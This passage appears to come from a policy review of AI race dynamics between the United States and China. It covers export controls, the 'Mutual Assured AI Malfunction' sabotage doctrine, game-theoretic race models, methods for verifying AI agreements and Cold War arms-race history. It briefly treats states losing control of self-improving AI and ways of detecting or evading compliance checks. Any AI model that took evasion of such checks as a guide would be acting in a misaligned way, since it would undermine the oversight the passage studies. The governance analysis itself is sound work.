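Anthropic replies that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Its Made in China 2025 strategy and national chip investment fund both began years before the controls. Feith adds that China built strong industries in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions. In his view, China is struggling with advanced chips because the controls deny it time, tools and know-how, so relaxing them would help it become self-sufficient.

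This is a good answer to the idea that selling China more chips would persuade it to stop making its own, but a weaker answer to the worry about containment. Although China was already building chip factories before the controls, the controls could still have expanded that programme and led the government to conclude that the United States was hostile. Chinese AI executives' complaints about shortages show that the controls hurt, but not how they have changed the government's view of American intentions.

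Export controls also apply whether or not China races, and the same penalty either way doesn't change a state's choice. If we subtract 1 from all of B's outcomes in the assurance game, B still needs to be 67 percent confident of A's restraint before it holds back. The controls probably do hurt a racing state more than a restrained one, since racing takes more chips, but the difference would be much larger if the United States offered to relax them in return for restraint it could verify.

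Suppose the controls make racing worth 1 less to B and leave the value of restraint unchanged. B then needs to be only 33 percent confident that A will hold back. If B was already 50 percent confident, the controls move it from racing to restraint. But if the controls also convince B that A is hostile, and B's confidence falls to 30 percent, B still races.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher form of pressure, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If each side knows this, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The theory predicts that both will avoid the most threatening kinds of development and accept more scrutiny of their projects.

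In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) identify one development that should clearly provoke sabotage: a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They think this "intelligence recursion" could give a state an overwhelming lead or cause it to lose control of its AI, so even its allies would have reason to object.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practicing MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since a government deciding whether to start a project only has to expect that somebody will stop it.

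*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why an AI race might need a threat of this kind. Consider a state thinking about a nuclear first strike. It has a probability π of disarming its enemy and gaining a prize *V*. Otherwise it suffers a disaster that costs *D*, and it pays *I* to act in either case. It gains by striking only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π.

A worse disaster makes a strike much less attractive. If π is one-half and *I* is 1, raising *D* from 10 to 100 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 12 to 102. In the paper's model of an AI race, however, *D* does not affect the decision to deploy, because a state that waits is just as exposed to catastrophe as one that deploys. If a waiting state could reliably stop its rival, waiting would reduce the danger, and fear of catastrophe could again restrain both sides.

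David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a group of RAND researchers doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 and an attempt costs 10. If holding back is worth nothing, a state will try unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. If holding back is worth 50, because the state's rival will also hold back and leave it secure, anything above a 40 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. The threat therefore works much better when the state believes it will be safe if it complies.

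Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a rival. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less dangerous methods if only the most dangerous ones were likely to provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it for good. They count this among its advantages because both sides slow down.

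Critics also complain that nobody has said exactly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. For instance, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because automated AI research, unlike a cyberattack on a power grid, might look like ordinary business. Abecassis warns that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years.

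The greatest danger is that sabotage could start a war. A government might act on poor intelligence against a project that was years from success, and the victim might retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk and that MAIM would reduce it through regular talks, inspections and agreed stages of escalation. Their argument is reasonable if governments would otherwise attack each other without warning. But Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research. If they are right, openly adopting MAIM could lead governments to see AI projects as targets when they would otherwise have ignored them.

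### Rewards and punishments between competitors

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares punishment with reward in a model of a technology race. Each team either takes safety precautions or skips them to move faster. The first to finish wins a very large prize, but a disaster may wipe out the gains of a team that skipped precautions. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

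Suppose reckless teams move at speed 1.5. When their risk of disaster is above 33 percent, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful. But careful behavior spreads by itself only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between those figures, teams copy the reckless ones even though this leaves them all worse off. Matching a competitor's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, didn't help here.

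Han and colleagues then let careful teams punish reckless ones by slowing them down, which also slows the careful teams. The figures below follow from their formulas for a race of 100 steps in which punishment slows both teams by the same amount.

| Speed that each side loses | Careful teams that punish tend to displace reckless ones when the risk of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
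| 1.125 | 56% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

Punishment works even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target, as long as it is severe. In the last row, neither team makes progress, so the reckless team can't win the prize.

A careful team can reward another careful team by slowing itself down to speed the other up, but this helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. The 78 percent threshold falls to 44 percent if the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, but doesn't change if the gain and loss are equal. Teams that give rewards remain rare because careful teams that accept rewards without giving any do better. Over most of the range that Han and colleagues tested, punishment reduced recklessness at least as well as reward.

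When the danger is below 33 percent, everyone benefits from faster development, which effective punishment can suppress but rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which of these situations they are in.

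The model fits companies better than it fits the United States and China. Its teams learn by copying others in a population of 100, and reckless teams never retaliate when careful ones punish them. Two governments have hardly anyone to copy, and each may think it is the careful one. In the model, a disaster also wipes out only the reckless team's gains, whereas losing control of superintelligence could harm everyone.

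### What a state could offer

The obvious rewards for restraint are chips, access to markets and a share of what AI produces. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, who took the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their model. Stafford and Trager found that a leader can gain by sharing some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race, unless the two are too close in ability, because the shared technology could then put the laggard ahead.

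Chips make an awkward reward because the recipient can use them to race. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, says in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that rewards tend to work best when the benefits continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. Renting out computing power in data centers abroad would fit this advice better than selling chips, since the owner can end a rental. Feith, however, wants Congress to restrict Chinese companies' access to these rentals, which he considers a loophole in the controls.

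A state could also give away safety research, as the United States did with locks for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that rivals would probably adopt a method that worked and that sharing it would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race.

A better method of controlling AI may make the AI more useful and racing more tempting, whereas a lock on a nuclear warhead doesn't make the explosion any bigger. Suppose shared research reduces the harm from racing, *c*, from 3 to 1, the two values in the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model. If both countries were going to race anyway, each gets 5 instead of 3. But when *c* was 3, each would have held back if it expected the other to, and both would have received 6. When *c* is 1, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Sharing safety research is therefore most valuable when a race is already under way or very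 hard to prevent.

This problem would be smaller if the research made safety easier to achieve as well as making disasters less likely. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers face little pressure to cut corners when θ is low, because building a capable system then doesn't make safety much harder. Research that lowered θ would let both countries stay careful without falling behind.

### Where the tools conflict

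Mueller's chapter is about how a state can prevent attacks on its AI projects, but the same tools affect a race. He sorts them into three approaches:

| Approach | What it involves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Defending AI projects so that attacks fail, or weakening the attacker first | The state pays in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains undefended |
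| Threaten and respond | Making an attack too costly | The attacker may doubt the threat or expect to remain anonymous |
| Reassure and reward | Making peace more attractive than an attack | The rival may not believe in the state's good intentions or that the benefits will last |

A government cannot pursue all of these measures fully at once. Protecting its projects may remove a rival's reassurance that it could still stop the government's bid for dominance. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but increase its power. The forces needed to carry out a threat can frighten a rival that had no plans to attack.

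MAIM depends on vulnerability, so Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet companies have good reasons to improve security, including preventing theft. Export controls conflict with rewards more directly, because a state that withholds chips to keep its lead can offer them in exchange for restraint only if it is willing to give up some of that lead.

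Some measures do little to threaten a rival. Mueller recommends two of them, spreading AI infrastructure out so that no single attack could cripple it and getting better at identifying who is behind covert attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a broader policy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. This would not stop a rival from racing, but a country that could survive coming second would have less need to race.

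In the same collection as Mueller, James Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states are already safer than they may think. He doubts that AGI would let one of them be confident of destroying another's well-protected nuclear forces, or build a defense that could stop every way of delivering a bomb. If he is right, the winner of a race could not safely invade the loser, and both sides have less reason to race, but their leaders would have to believe this. Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to exaggerate it.

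## Whether rivals can watch each other without making the race worse

Verified agreements and threats of sabotage both require each state to see some of what the other is building. But a state that learns how close its rival is may hurry, and a state that admits inspectors may show them where to attack. Supporters of agreements therefore tend to favor more openness between rivals, while people who mainly want to win the race tend to favor more secrecy.

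### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster and gets a payoff of 0.

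A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

The following chances of disaster come from their formulas for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | µ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
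|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. Disaster is then likely only when both teams are weak, because a strong team would be careful and still win. When each team knows both capabilities, even a strong leader cuts corners if the other team is close behind.

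Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can match the leader's score only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the follower stops trying to catch up once *s* is at most Δ/*e*. If *e* is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader has to accept a 70 percent chance of disaster to stay ahead.

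The last row of the table is an exception, because knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. Information matters less when more teams are racing. With five teams and the values in the first row, the three figures become 60, 67 and 67 percent.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a measure of how decisive a lead is, *m*. If one state's score is higher by *g*, its chance of winning is

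1/(1 + e^(−*mg*)),

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and not enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20.

In the main example, the race is safer when states know both capabilities than when each knows only its own, provided *m* is below about 6. Above that, it is more dangerous. The states may learn that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they may cut corners. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the calming effect is stronger.

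Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results on nuclear fission. By 1942, American and British officials had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would require, and the United States began spending heavily to build one. If AI follows this pattern, sharing information about capabilities would be safest early and most dangerous near the end.

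Emery-Xu and colleagues have weaker historical evidence that openness calms a one-sided race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers think the Soviet Union could have prevented a dangerous build-up by proving what it really had. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it learned it was ahead, although it may have ordered many of those missiles earlier.

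The atomic bomb raises a similar doubt. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

Both models deal with knowledge of a rival's *capability*. Neither lets a state watch how carefully its rival is behaving and respond, which an agreement requires. Evidence that a rival is keeping its promises could therefore calm a race even when evidence of its technical progress would not. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make agreements harder by undermining trust.

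### The case against ambiguity

In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than the period before it, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what would provoke them. Satellites can count missiles, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it depends on code, data and private computing clusters. She compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

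Kreps would shorten the period by developing AGI faster, while giving the main governments enough information to follow each other's progress. They could look at published test results, the amount of computing power and companies' disclosures about their models. She also expects AGI to help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, which could prevent some misunderstandings.

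Her argument depends more on openness than on speed. Faster development in secret would give governments less time to make sense of what they saw. She assumes moderate openness, but concedes that a state may fall behind if it discloses its progress while its rival does not, which gives each side a reason to hide its progress.

Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous in itself. AI companies sometimes used to hold back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically took days or weeks. He adds that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let the companies relax their safeguards if competitors did. Under such policies, learning that a competitor is careless can lead a company to relax its own safeguards.

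Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would make the ambiguous period very long. But according to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they are right, this dangerous period will be shorter than she feared, but governments will have less time to agree on what to disclose.

Part of the disagreement is about which disaster to prevent. Armstrong and colleagues study accidents caused by haste, whereas Kreps focuses mostly on wars caused by misjudgment. Evidence that two countries are equally advanced may reassure each that the other is not about to dominate it, but also tempt both to cut corners on safety. Evidence that one is far ahead may slow the race but make a preventive attack more attractive. Ambiguity can also help here because, as Patell and Guest argue, a state that doubts its rival's future power needs less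 reassurance.

### Why states refuse inspections

States usually need more than published test results to check a rival's conduct. A state could prove that it was keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states rarely allow this, even though arms races are very expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also learn how to attack the country.

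In their model, State B promises not to develop a new weapon and State A monitors it. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, B will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in one period |
| τ | Chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded |
| *S* | Reward that B loses if A discovers the cheating |
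| *G* | What B gains by having the weapon, compared with being punished |
| *k* | Cost of the effort |

Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1. A needs at least a 39 percent chance of detecting the effort in each period if *G* is 100, and at least a 94 percent chance if *G* is 200.

A also learns more about B's defenses when it monitors B more closely. Beyond some point, A would do better to attack B, or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned, than to keep the agreement. If that point comes when the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, an agreement is possible when *G* is 100 but not when it is 200.

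If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces and question the office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

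Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if inspections had not endangered Saddam. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted them, but a government that already wanted to remove him might have found another reason to invade.

They find the same problem between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could monitor without inspections. They accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles only after negotiators found a way to protect other military secrets.

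These three settings matter because their arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman's narrower conclusion, that this fear prevented a substantial share of possible agreements, is easier to defend.

They suggest that a neutral third party could inspect a country and report only whether it was complying, provided that neither side could influence the inspectors or steal their findings. Better satellites and sensors could also reduce the need for inspections. Agreements should be easier between open societies, which already reveal more about themselves. An agreement between the United States and China should therefore be harder, because China is much less open.

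In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can also lead rivals to accept arms control. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may adopt lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception may take a chance on intensive inspections.

### The dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain that the problem's severity depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely, and if the technology is deeply embedded, they will see many unrelated secrets in the process.

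| | Few other uses | Embedded in many activities |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses are easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreement possible if states restrict inspections |
| Military uses are hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: close inspection needed, but states can tolerate it | Drones and cyber weapons: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies this way and found that states had almost always failed to control those in the dead zone. A technology can also move between categories. Talks on long-range missiles failed in 1964, partly because the missiles resembled civilian space rockets. By the 1970s, the superpowers kept their missiles in remote underground silos, which made them much easier to recognize.

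Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in the dead zone. They suggest that AI could let an army convert a civilian drone network to military use in hours instead of months. They also reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other forces, but an inspector of AI models might learn a great deal.

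The 2023 data support this only indirectly. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. They have therefore extended a pattern from drones and cyber weapons to a technology their data set did not cover.

Their argument is also strongest against rules that allow civilian uses and forbid military ones. An agreement to stop training any AI system above a certain scale would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1930s, when governments could in theory have banned all motor vehicles instead of limiting military ones. Such a ban would have been easier to monitor but extremely expensive. A broad limit on AI would likewise protect more secrets but prevent useful products and research.

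### What a state could check

Engineers are trying to reduce that cost with tools that answer a narrow question about a computer system without revealing everything else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which the hardware engineering company published after the July 2026 staff letter, gives three examples of claims that a developer might prove:

- Its chips are only running finished models, not training new ones.
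- The model on those chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- A training run is using agreed code and data.

Rivals would learn little about automated AI research from the first claim, because a finished model can do research too. The second claim would be more useful if the agreed tests showed what the model could do.

IFP describes four main technical methods, which could supplement human inspectors.

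| Method | How it would work | Readiness in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | They visit data centers and examine the systems | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Data center meters | Devices record power use and similar signals to infer what kind of work the chips are doing | Recognizing the work reliably is still a research problem |
| Mechanisms in chips | Secure hardware helps prove how someone is using the chip | Nvidia has a less robust version |
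| Spot checks | A trusted system repeats a small sample of the computing and compares the results | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI examines secret material, reports only whether there was a violation and then has its memory wiped | No mature version |

A small amount of monitoring could be enough if inspectors use random spot checks. Suppose an inspector reruns a random 1 percent of all computing jobs. A forbidden training run that used 100 jobs would have a 63 percent chance of being detected, and one that used 300 would have a 95 percent chance. This assumes that each check is accurate, and that the cheat can neither predict which jobs the inspector will choose nor keep any jobs out of the sample.

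An AI inspector could, in principle, come close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals nothing except compliance. A state could then learn that its rival was keeping an agreement without learning how close the rival was in the race, which would avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues identify. But each side would have to trust the inspector. A country that suspected its rival of tampering with the AI, or of recovering its memory, would have the same objection that Saddam had to human inspectors.

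None of these technical methods is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them, and most of the promising ones have no working prototype. Amodo expects any practical system to combine technical checks with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Amodo has an interest in promoting this technology because it builds it, but a second company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its test system and publish any failures.

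IFP wants a larger test in which teams would run small computing clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. It also proposes building a complete data center that outsiders can verify. It warns that until such tools work, "pacing" may become a euphemism for a pause, because governments could check a shutdown more easily than limits on a few dangerous activities.

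### Finding what a rival has not declared

Even perfect checks on declared data centers would not show that a country had no others. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of cheating at declared sites, while intelligence agencies would find a secret site 40 percent of the time. A country that wanted to cheat would use a secret site, so the chance of detection would be 40 percent. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, that would be just enough when *G* was 100 and far too little when it was 200.

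IFP leaves this search to intelligence agencies, which could use satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. These methods don't require the other side to let inspectors in, so they largely avoid the danger of exposing its military secrets. Large data centers are also easier to find than software, because they use a lot of power and give off heat.

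Records of chip sales are useful only if they account for most of the chips. If the smuggling estimate Feith cited is right, American records already miss about a third of China's computing power. They will miss more as China makes more of its own chips. Secret sites will also become easier to hide if developers need less computing power each year to train a system of the same ability.

If a state saw a suspicious building on a rival's military base in satellite images, it would probably ask to look inside. The rival might refuse because it was hiding a data center or something unrelated, such as a weapons laboratory. Tools that protect secrets at declared sites would not help, because the rival would first have to let inspectors in to install them.

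## How arms rivals answered build-ups and unilateral restraint

A government may watch its rival's arms programme closely but not respond to it, because what it builds depends on its own generals, factories and budget. If so, restraint or pressure from outside would make little difference. The Cold War is the best case for testing this, since the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades and sometimes held back without waiting for a treaty.

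### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, produced the best-known theory of how rivals respond to each other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that it describes how quickly two countries' levels of arms, *x* and *y*, change:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

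rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *a* and *b* "fatigue", because a country that already spends heavily finds it harder to spend more. He called *g* and *h* "grievance", which makes a country arm even if its rival has no arms.

Suppose *k* and *l* are 0.5, *a* and *b* are 1, and *g* and *h* are 10. Both countries then settle at 20. If country A cuts its arms to 10 and keeps them there, country B gradually falls to 15. If *l* were 0, B would not respond to the cut. If *k* and *l* were both above 1, every increase by one country would lead to a larger increase by the other, and both arsenals would grow without limit.

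The equations also show how easily an observer can miss a reaction. Suppose A stops building at 20 while B starts from nothing. B will build until it also has 20. If A cuts to 16 in the meantime, B will stop at 18. B builds in both cases, even though it is responding to A throughout and ends up with less because of A's cut.

Richardson tested his theory on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the unstable version of his theory predicts, but it can also grow that way for purely domestic reasons or because both sides are responding to a third party. Smith reports that most surveys of later research found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. The best exception was India and Pakistan, whose spending seemed to follow the pattern from 1962 until about 1997. The pattern broke down at roughly the time both became nuclear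 powers.

*Arms Race Modeling* looked at 12 pairs of countries commonly described as racing and found that in most of them, neither side's military spending helped predict the other's. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. It found that rivals' spending had a small effect on a country's own spending, which could not be distinguished from zero. Spending by all the countries that mattered to its security, friendly or not, had a clear effect, perhaps because neighbors copy each other's equipment or face the same dangers.

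These results count against the idea that rivals' budgets rise and fall together in a regular way, but they are weaker evidence about particular weapons. A country can answer a new missile defense by fitting more warheads to its missiles, which may barely show in its total spending and may take years. Smith also warns that researchers have so many choices of measure, period and method that they can keep searching until the figures support what they already believed. Richardson said his equations described only "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

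### "When we cut, they build"

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told a congressional committee in 1979: "Soviet spending has shown no response to U.S. restraint. When we build ..." This is the most quoted judgment on American restraint, and many of the former officials interviewed for *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) still cited it.

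According to a Pentagon paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American military spending fell 35 percent in real terms between 1969 and 1975, while Soviet spending rose steadily. But much of the American cut came from winding down the Vietnam War, so Soviet planners had no particular reason to see it as a concession to them.

In 1965 the Soviet Union also had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, only a few hundred. A country trying to catch up from that position would keep building for years after its rival stopped, as country B does in the example above. Brown's observation is therefore what we would expect whether the Soviets were ignoring American forces or trying to match them.

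Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, repeated the remark in slightly different words to a Senate committee in January 1981, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He then said that an American build-up was "the best way to get the Soviets to stop". But if the Soviets kept building regardless of what America did, an American build-up could not make them stop. Weinberger's policy depended on the Soviets responding to strength but not to restraint. That is possible, but Brown's remark doesn't show it.

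Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, had already made a more careful case against the idea of an arms race. Supporters of the idea said that American officials always overestimated Soviet plans, built too much in response and so provoked the Soviets into building more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) checked this against 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that US defense secretaries made between 1962 and 1971. Each forecast was a range.

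| Part of the forecast range | Times it exceeded the number the Soviets actually deployed |
|---|---|
| Bottom | 0 of 51 |
| Middle | 2 of 51 |
| Top | 9 of 51 |

By Wohlstetter's count, which excludes missiles already under construction, the Soviets added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the middle of the forecasts implied. His figures begin just after the "missile gap", so they leave out the American overestimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s. He replied that Americans had underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles by about as much in the same years.

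Wohlstetter also questioned whether a larger threat must produce a larger response. A larger threat might persuade a government that competing is hopeless, while a rival's restraint might tempt it to build because it could now get ahead more easily. In a second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, he suggested that this temptation could partly explain why the Soviets went on to build more missiles than the Americans had. He added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with an endless upward spiral.

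His figures refute the claim that exaggerated fear drove American spending throughout the 1960s. He studied American forecasts and budgets, so his figures don't show that the Soviets were indifferent to American forces. The Soviet build-up he described began after the American one and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union was far behind and had to back down.

Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that each side took account of the other, but dispute that America led and the Soviets followed. They cite a Pentagon history that found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and a 1995 study that concluded that the Soviets reacted to American advances in technology, while the needs of their own arms industry mostly determined how many weapons they made. If this is right, America would have influenced Moscow more by not developing a new kind of weapon than by building fewer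 of an existing kind.

### Missile defense and multiple warheads

The clearest reactions came when one side threatened to make the other's missiles useless. In July 1964, an American satellite photographed a new type of launch site near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, analysts could see roads, fences and buildings but no missiles, and suspected the site was for shooting down American warheads.

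The surest way to defeat such a system was to send more warheads than it had interceptors. If the Soviets had 100 interceptors around a city, at least 50 of 150 warheads would get through. The cheapest way to do this was to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, an arrangement known as MIRV. Many American officers had disliked MIRV because they thought it would be an excuse to buy fewer missiles. They changed their minds after the discovery at Tallinn, and in November 1964 the government decided to go ahead.

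The Tallinn system turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. The CIA had identified a missile with three boosters and no wings, which suggested a missile defense. In 1967 the agency decided that its analysts had misread a shadow and that the missile did have wings, which meant it was designed to fly within the atmosphere. The Soviets were building a real missile defense around Moscow, but they finished only 64 of its launchers. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said in *Long Road to Reykjavik* that Washington had made the "reasonable--but perhaps incorrect--assumption" that the Soviets would extend it to the whole country.

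In late 1966, McNamara argued in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that a heavy American missile defense would force the Soviets to add offensive missiles, leaving neither country safer. He listed faster work on the Poseidon submarine missile and a new land-based missile with three separately aimed warheads as ways for the United States to adjust to Soviet changes. In a public speech in September 1967, he warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon" but also announced a light missile defense, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, attributes the missile defense decision partly to pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

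The Soviets then developed multiple warheads of their own, and American strategists began to worry that these could destroy American missiles in their silos. Each side also wanted multiple warheads for other reasons, such as hitting more targets for the same money. But the order of events and the documents show that fear of Soviet missile defenses mattered a good deal in Washington. When the two governments agreed in 1972 to keep missile defenses very small, the United States kept its multiple warheads anyway. Restraint that could have prevented a rival's reaction may therefore fail to reverse it later.

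To test what restraint could do, former Pentagon official Paul C. Warnke proposed in 1975 that the United States suspend many of its new weapons programmes and go further if Moscow froze its own build-up. His grandson recounts the proposal in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019). Washington never tried this on the scale he wanted, but governments on both sides tried narrower versions, some before 1975 and some after.

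### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the West to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States and Britain were about to begin their own, which continued through the summer. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. The Soviets resumed testing in the autumn and set off their last two bombs in the first days of November. After that, none of the three countries tested for 34 months.

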